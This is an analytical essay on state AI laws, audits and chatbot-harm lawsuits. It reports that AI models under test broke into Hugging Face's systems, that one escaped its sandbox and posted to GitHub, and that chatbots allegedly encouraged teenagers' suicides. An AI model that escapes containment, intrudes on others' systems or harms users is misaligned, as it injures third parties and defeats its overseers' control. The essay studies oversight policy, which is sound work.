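Supporters of SB 53 said it would make existing practice compulsory. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Senator Scott Wiener's office said that it codified the companies' voluntary commitments. A lab that published a framework when the law took effect may therefore not have been doing any new safety work. For the leading labs, the new duties mostly concerned information: sending summaries to the state, explaining changes to the framework, and giving employees a channel for complaints.

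In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is a sensible response to a law that punishes broken promises, because a company can make more ambitious commitments in the voluntary document without risking a fine. It also means that the state can enforce only the compliance framework, which is more cautious.

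Anthropic had argued that without SB 53, competition would push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The law doesn't seem to have prevented this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a recent finding from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Some of these changes may predate the law, and SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it gives reasons. But a working commitment device would lead companies to keep such promises.

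A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company writes for itself. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the group, the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that risk level to prevent the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework, whose wording it called ambiguous, required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. SB 53 thus lets a company benefit from its own unclear drafting, whereas an outside standard would have left less room for this argument.

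Two outside indices try to compare the companies:

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and their use. In the December 2025 edition the average fell from 58 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. New indicators and newly added companies account for some of the fall.
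- For the AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies on their safety practices, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute also supported SB 53, so it is not a neutral party.

Both sets of scores come from just before SB 53 took effect, so they are only a baseline for judging the law. The AI Safety Index comes closer than the transparency index to measuring safety work, but its experts still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Neither index measures how much staff time or computing power a lab puts into safety work, and a change in that would be the most direct sign that the law had an effect.

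### An incident outside the law

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was hurt, and the incident did not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

SB 53 exempts tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED therefore overstated the exemption when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The state could perhaps have argued that the incident belonged in the fourth category, but it would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 might have covered the case more easily. It would have counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident if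 this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a few days earlier, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, someone else might have traced the attack to it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The public learned more from these announcements than it would have from reports under SB 53, which would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and been confidential. But the announcements can't show how often such incidents happen because, as KQED pointed out, a company that discloses nothing may still have had incidents.

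The clearest new safety work of the year came after this incident. In September OpenAI said that it had isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It said it now also required an alignment evaluation, a check on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before using its new Astra model more widely inside the company. OpenAI said the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

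SB 53 probably played a minor part in the pause. The law requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which may have influenced the decision, but the break-in did not trigger any duty under the incident rules. An embarrassing accident seems to have had more effect than the rule already in force, as with reactor owners after Three Mile Island.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the bill.

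OpenAI's request suggests that it had learned from the incident. It asked for precautions against the kind of failure it had just experienced, and it had already begun paying for many of them. A rule requiring these precautions would therefore add little to OpenAI's costs while obliging its rivals to take on similar ones.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expanded rules could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller developers. The thresholds in SB 53 weaken this argument. Unless California lowered them, most start-ups would be exempt, and the rivals that would have to pay, such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, can afford it. The rules could still hurt a company that has only just become large enough to be covered. Kimura also thought the protections might be needed even if they created a moat.

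OpenAI's concern for its reputation explains the timing of its proposal better than a wish to block competitors does. It had just admitted losing control of its own models, and asking for regulation was a way to show officials and investors that it took the problem seriously. This motive doesn't make the proposal less useful, and it matters less to the public than whether the rule would reduce the danger.

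Constantin notes that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an incident KQED describes, in which another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's separate request for stronger security would still apply to such an escape. But if legislators adopted OpenAI's definition, developers might not have to watch for escapes that don't threaten another company's data, even though these could be useful early warnings. A company that expects a stricter rule anyway has good reason to propose the definition first.

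On September 9, OpenAI next endorsed four other California bills, which were already awaiting Newsom's decision (Nair, 2026), so it had less chance to shape their text. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, the bills dealt with independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. Going by these descriptions, none of them would have extended SB 53's incident rules to models in testing.

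Two of the four bills concern outside checks, which legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier to satisfy business groups. OpenAI's support for these two is better evidence of a change of mind than its August request, because an outside assessor can find problems that a company would rather not publish. But legislators had finished writing the bills by September, so OpenAI could gain credit for supporting them without having worked to pass them. It also continued to call on Congress for mandatory national rules, as it had called for federal regulation when it opposed SB 1047. Its position on who should regulate AI had changed much less than its position on what the rules should contain.

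## Illinois in 2026: a proposed liability shield and mandatory audits

In the spring of 2026 the Illinois legislature considered two bills that used disclosure in opposite ways. SB 3444 would have freed frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety documents. SB 315 required the largest developers to publish similar documents and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. SB 3444 never got out of committee, while SB 315 became law in July. OpenAI supported both bills, and Anthropic supported only SB 315.

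### What a developer would have had to do for the shield

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February. Under the bill, a developer that met certain conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

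To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release. At release, it had to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks. The protocol had to cover seven matters, including tests, danger thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer had to give only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crossed a threshold. It had to state whether it used outside assessors but didn't have to use any. It could also remove trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining what it had removed.

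These conditions had exceptions. A developer needed no new documents for a model if it foresaw no material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The leading labs already had to publish such documents under California's SB 53, so they could probably have obtained the Illinois shield without publishing anything new.

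The duty to follow the protocol was the strongest condition, because it applied to what a developer did as well as what it wrote. But the duty ended when the developer released the model. Although the protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm after release, a developer that neglected this monitoring would have kept the shield unless the neglect was reckless. A vague protocol would also have put the shield at less risk than an ambitious one, because it would have been harder to break. The bill did not provide for audits, so a court might have been the first outsider to check whether a developer had followed its protocol, and only after a disaster.

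A large developer that ignores California's SB 53 can be fined. Under SB 3444, a developer that published nothing would only have gone without the liability shield, so disclosure would have been a condition of legal protection. A lab that had already published the documents to comply with SB 53 would have needed to do almost nothing more to meet that condition.

### OpenAI's case and the objections to it

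OpenAI sent Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team to testify for the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), Niedermeyer argued that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and that state laws could work if they led towards a common federal system. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. These are reasons to have the same disclosure rules everywhere, but not to free companies that follow those rules from liability.

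OpenAI could have made a better argument from the history of medical implants, where fear of lawsuits drove suppliers out of the market until Congress exempted them. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI catastrophes. But the exemption for suppliers left liability with the implant makers, who could do the safety work. Under SB 3444, the others responsible for a critical harm would often have been unable to pay for it or to prevent it. Terrorists who use a model to build a weapon won't pay damages, and when a model acts on its own there may be no human wrongdoer. A business that used the developer's model could still have been liable, but it usually can't retrain the model.

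Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Weil called the approach of SB 3444 "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil also thought the nuclear liability cap was a poor precedent, because scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters but no such agreement about AI. Weil said that having the government cover the worst AI losses without comparable regulation "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

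Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind. Lior thinks it would be very hard to prove that a developer intended a harm involving AI. This comparison assumes that courts would treat building a frontier model as a highly dangerous activity, and they may not. If courts required proof of negligence, or if victims couldn't show that a model caused their injuries, developers would face less liability under current law, and the shield would reduce that liability by less.

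The recklessness test could also have discouraged developers from looking for dangers. A company is usually reckless if it knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. A developer that tested its model thoroughly, found a danger and released the model regardless would have been easier to sue than one that never looked. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, which would have limited this problem a little, but the developer chose the tests.

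### What the shield does to the incentive to take care

The worked model of a lab gives a rough idea of how much safety work a shield could remove. Suppose that $60 million of the lab's $100 million in expected yearly liability comes from critical harms, and that a shield like the one in SB 3444 applies everywhere the lab could be sued. The lab then has only $40 million at stake:

| | Without a shield | With a shield |
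|---|---|---|
| Expected liability before any effort ($ million) | 100 | 40 |
| Safety spending ($ million) | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Influence spending ($ million) | 16.7 | 9.0 |
| Harm left, as % of harm with no effort | 68 | 93 |

The shield cuts the lab's combined spending and expected damages by about $23 million a year, so the lab would be willing to spend up to that amount on protocols and reports to qualify. If critical harms make up more than about 68 percent of its expected liability, the lab stops safety work altogether. Influence spending also falls because the lab has less left to lobby about, so a drop in lobbying across the industry would not show that the shield was working.

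These figures leave out what the lab spent to win the shield and the incentive that the recklessness test preserves. They also rest on the assumption that the same safety work reduces large and small harms equally. Some safety work, such as preventing a model from leaking customers' data, would pay for itself anyway. The work most at risk prevents only catastrophes, such as stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon.

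The shield would have started at $1 billion of damage, which the largest labs could pay in full, so it would have removed liability for disasters where the threat of paying damages could still deter negligence. Shavell's analysis suggests that liability does little to prevent a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Under the shield, a developer could also have owed damages for negligence if its model seriously injured 99 people but nothing if it injured 100.

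A liability shield could lead a lab to do more safety work than liability alone would, if the legislature protected only developers that met a demanding outside standard and checked that they did. Shavell's negligence rule can work this way on a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. SB 3444 required documents instead, and a lab will spend only what it must to obtain the shield.

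### How the bill failed

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company backed another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

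Anthropic opposed the shield even though it would have protected the company too and could have saved it money. This was consistent with its 2024 proposal for California, which would have made developers with weak safety plans share liability for catastrophes. But Anthropic risked very little by opposing the shield, because it was unlikely to pass. Cunningham himself wrote in April that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to be in the final bill. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI project said that 90 percent of Illinois residents it had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as Wisor described it didn't mention the bill's conditions, and fewer people might have opposed the exemption if it had.

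The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

In the worked model, labs leave broad shields to trade associations because each lab would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. OpenAI's public support for SB 3444 doesn't fit this prediction well, since the shield would have covered all its rivals. But one witness and a few statements cost almost nothing, so OpenAI would have saved little by leaving the lobbying to others. Anthropic's opposition also conflicts with the model's assumption that labs are identical and all want the same shield. A joint campaign is harder to organise if labs compete partly on their reputation for caution.

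### Who audits a lab under SB 315

*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both openly endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it in May. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in can't be what first persuaded it to accept mandatory audits. OpenAI had also gone from backing a liability shield in April to backing a law without one. Perhaps it cared more about having similar rules in every state, as it had told legislators, or perhaps it settled for SB 315 once the shield seemed sure to fail.

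Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president had not passed similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He was alleging regulatory capture, but two of the companies with the most at stake had just supported his bill. They may have supported it because they wanted effective regulation or because it would cost them little.

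Much of the law follows California's SB 53. Its main duties apply to the same large developers, which must publish the same kind of self-written safety framework from 2028. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The main addition is the annual audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

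The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the state doesn't license auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest under the Act, and therefore whether an auditor can sell the developer other services.

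The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor must describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe or the framework is good enough, so a developer that commits to little in its framework should pass if it meets those commitments.

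Even so, such an audit could have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had access to internal documents and been required to judge, in a signed report, whether OpenAI had complied.

The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of, or access to, all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. It may require auditors to read them on its premises and may stop them from copying documents or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials also get the redacted version.

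A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement about its compliance, or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act sets no such penalty for an auditor that files a false report.

Unlike SB 3444, the new law leaves liability intact, stating that its duties don't limit any remedy under existing law. An injured person can't sue over a breach of the Act, but could sue under existing law and use a published audit as evidence that the developer had ignored its own precautions. For a large lab, such lawsuits are probably a bigger financial risk than the fines. The audit therefore gives the lab a stronger incentive to follow its precautions, but also to choose a lenient auditor.

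### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks the auditor comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have annual environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as companies normally do around the world, but the rules otherwise looked strict. The state pollution board had to recertify auditors every two years and could disqualify them for inaccurate reports, and a plant could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

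In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the pollution board. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

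- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The fee was about $700 for the least accurate quarter, $800 for the next quarter and $1,050 for the rest.

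The researchers also checked how honest auditors were under the old system by having independent staff repeat readings at a sample of plants. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings exceeded the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings did. Auditors reported 73 percent of readings as just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Some auditors were probably also skipping measurements, because plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant.

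The new system made auditors much more honest. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollution, while the estimate for air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the overall reduction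 fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Organic waste in water helps to explain why. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average at more than four times the limit.

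Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes support each other. For instance, a plant could still pay an auditor on the side if nobody repeated the readings. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

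Plants had good reason to care about honest reports because the board could close them or cut off their water and electricity. It had disconnected about 10 percent of the plants in the study at least once in the previous year. It saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which fits the finding that the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Under the old system, the board thought the audits were too unreliable to use. Industry sued to abolish them on the grounds that the board didn't act on them, and lost.

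### Company-chosen auditors in Illinois and Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 also relies on auditors that companies choose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six participating companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

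The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

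| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Independent staff | Nobody regularly | Nobody announced so far |
| Standard for the audit | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | The Act and the developer's own framework | The company's own standards, as far as announced |
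| Penalty for the audited company | Fines, closure, loss of power and water | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

On most of these points SB 315 resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. The old Gujarat rules were stricter in some ways, since they required auditors to be certified and to give up a client after three years. Illinois does forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor would still know that a harsh report could lose it next year's contract. Six large companies might make up nearly all the market for these audits, so an auditor that offended one of them could lose a big share of its potential business.

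There are also reasons to expect better results in Illinois. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, whereas a developer in Illinois must publish most of its report, with the lead auditor's signature. Journalists, rivals and former employees can then look for mistakes. An accounting firm or research group auditing a developer would also have more reputation to lose than a small company selling pollution readings for a few hundred dollars.

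Illinois followed American financial auditing in letting companies choose their auditors, and this precedent is the usual defence of the practice, but it left out the supervisor that financial auditors have. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created that supervisor, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

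Illinois could easily copy parts of the Gujarat experiment. SB 315 already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could raise the fee to pay for the audits and let the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors. Few organisations can audit a frontier lab, so random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Repeat checks might be easier, since a second auditor could run the same tests on a saved copy of a model, which, unlike chimney smoke, doesn't change between visits.

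Better auditing would still leave two differences from Gujarat. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a state limit, while an AI auditor will often have to decide whether a company followed its own loosely worded plan, which gives a lenient auditor more room to approve without telling a detectable lie. The penalties are also too small to have the same effect, since a lab that delays a major release to complete its promised tests could easily lose more than $1 million in sales. The Gujarat experiment showed that accurate reports reduced pollution when a regulator could act on them forcefully. In Illinois, accurate audits would have similar force only if publishing them led to lawsuits or frightened customers.

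The accord is weaker still. Companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so at first an auditor may have no agreed standard to apply. If the auditor helps write the standards, they may improve, but it will then be checking its own advice. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law but risks annoying the White House. Companies that need the administration's goodwill may worry about that more than about a fine from Illinois.

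Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. This could affect SB 315, which lets developers comply by following a federal rule if Illinois judges it at least roughly as strict. The federal rule would also have to require independent audits, so labs would gain from persuading the federal government to adopt lenient audit requirements and Illinois to accept them as equivalent.

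## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and what the companies changed

Audits in Illinois would matter most if injured people could use them in court. Since October 2024, families have sued AI companies over suicides and mental breakdowns that they blame on chatbots, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI on a single day. Courts have settled few of the legal questions. But the companies changed their products several times while the cases were pending, so the suits are more direct evidence than the state laws of how AI companies respond to liability.

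### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia brought the first of the leading cases after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she filed it in a federal court in Florida that October. Her son had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. She sued the company that runs it, its two founders, and Google, the only frontier developer among the defendants.

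Suits like hers combine several legal theories. In a design-defect claim, the victim argues that the company could have made the product safer, and in a failure-to-warn claim, that it kept quiet about a danger. Under strict liability, victims can win such claims without proving that the company was careless, but only if a product harmed them. Negligence also covers services, but victims must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

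American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Judges had refused to apply strict liability to a violent video game and to the literature of Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed the product claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia's complaints about missing age checks, missing tools for reporting problems and characters that imitated human mannerisms therefore counted as complaints about a product. What the characters said about sex and suicide could not support a product claim by itself, but the judge reasoned that those conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

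This ruling gives companies a clear reason to add age checks and reporting tools. The benefit of training a model to answer better is less certain, because a court might treat the answers as expression.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that so early in the case. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis of the question cursory (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). Law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). If an appeals court sided with Character.AI on speech, much of the industry's liability for chatbots could disappear without any lobbying.

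The judge let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting because Google had supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. In 2023, the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for an attack by terrorists who used its platform like everyone else. Courts applying this test consider how customised the help was, whereas the history of implants suggests asking who could have prevented the harm. The two approaches can conflict. A lab that sells the same model to every customer resembles Twitter, yet it can do far more to prevent dangerous answers than a company that rents out chips. Victims could still sue the lab directly as the maker of the model.

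No appeals court reviewed any of this. FIRE points out that a company in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The defendants settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). When one chatbot company pays to avoid a bad precedent, all of them benefit, much as they would if one of them won a liability shield.

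### The cases against OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life and helped him plan it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Plaintiffs in design cases often look for a safer alternative that the company could have used. The Raines argue that OpenAI already had one in its technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

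OpenAI replied that November. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, it argued that Adam had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The last point could help either side, because it shows that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation.

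Other families had sued by then. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit that blames the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin on ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model. In February 2026 a California court put twelve such cases, including the Raines', under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers told that judge in July that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. Lawyers who filed more suits in October expect them to join the same proceeding.

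### What the companies changed, and when

Character.AI and OpenAI made most of their main changes within weeks of a lawsuit, a hearing or a new law.

| Date | Legal or political event | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and reminders that its characters aren't real |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for users under 18 |
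| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans for better safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into chatbots and children; Garcia testifies to the Senate on September 16 | OpenAI announces plans for age prediction on September 16 and launches parental controls on September 29 |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 |
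| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with Garcia; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI starts using age prediction in ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | A California court coordinates twelve cases against OpenAI | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The changes announced closest to a lawsuit are the hardest to interpret. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post describing improvements it hoped to make, such as easier access to emergency services. It can't have designed new safeguards that day, and it must already have known about the gaps. The lawsuit may have determined when OpenAI announced the work without being the reason for it.

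OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, but it was also under pressure from government. The day before the suit, attorneys general from 44 states had warned the leading AI companies about chatbots and children. The FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing followed within three weeks of the suit. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, although neither Garcia nor the Raines had sued it. This suggests that companies were responding to more than individual lawsuits, but Meta is an imperfect comparison because it was about to face trials over children's use of Instagram.

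Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chat with minors is better evidence that liability mattered. It was the most drastic change in the table, and the company was small and faced suits mainly about minors. Like DuPont with implants, it gave up a group of customers that had become too risky. OpenAI, which has far more resources, kept its teenage users, with new restrictions. However, Character.AI acted a year after Garcia sued and one day after senators proposed their ban, so it may have been giving up a business it expected to lose anyway.

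Plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o in many of the suits, but low use could also explain why OpenAI withdrew it. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, so OpenAI lost little by removing it.

A lawsuit can also make a company slower to improve its product, since an improvement looks like an admission that the old version was unsafe. Courts usually keep such changes out of evidence when a victim tries to prove negligence. California doesn't apply that protection to strict product liability, so the Raines' lawyers might be able to show a jury what OpenAI fixed after Adam's death. OpenAI made changes anyway, either because it thought the risk of further deaths and lawsuits was greater or because public pressure left it little choice.

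Lawsuits therefore probably sped up changes that companies would have made later, and may have made some of those changes stricter. The dates don't show how large these effects were, because nobody knows what the companies would have done under scrutiny from legislators and journalists alone.

### Whether the changes work

Outside tests offer little help in judging the new safeguards. Fortune (2025) describes two that appeared in the month the Raines sued. In one, researchers asked chatbots questions about suicide but didn't try the long conversations common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion. In the other, staff of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as 13-year-olds. Both tests came before parental controls and age prediction, so they are useful only as a baseline.

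In October 2025, the same group published a comparison of GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. It gave both models 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and counted 52 harmful answers from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-5. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the version for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. If that is right, the comparison shows that the underlying model had not become safer on these prompts, but it does not measure how well the protections around the model work.

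In a better test, researchers would open accounts that behave like those of teenagers, hold conversations over several weeks, and record how often age prediction identifies the user as a minor and how often a parent gets a warning. OpenAI could run this test with its own data. But publishing a bad result would give plaintiffs evidence, so although the threat of lawsuits encourages the company to add safeguards, it also makes the company less willing to reveal how often they fail.

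### Defending, insuring and lobbying

Fighting a lawsuit counts as influence effort in the worked model, but it isn't necessarily rent-seeking, since a company that didn't cause a death is entitled to say so. OpenAI has defended itself on procedure as well as on the facts. When the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself sued in federal court, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was under way in state court. The judge refused and said the company had "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News.

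The terms of use are the easiest defence for a company to set up. It can forbid minors to use its chatbot without a parent's consent, or forbid anyone to bypass its filters, by adding a sentence to a document that few users read. If courts accepted that sentence as a full defence, the company would have much less reason to build age checks and stronger filters. If courts instead ask how easily an ordinary teenager could break the rule, the sentence won't help much without those safeguards.

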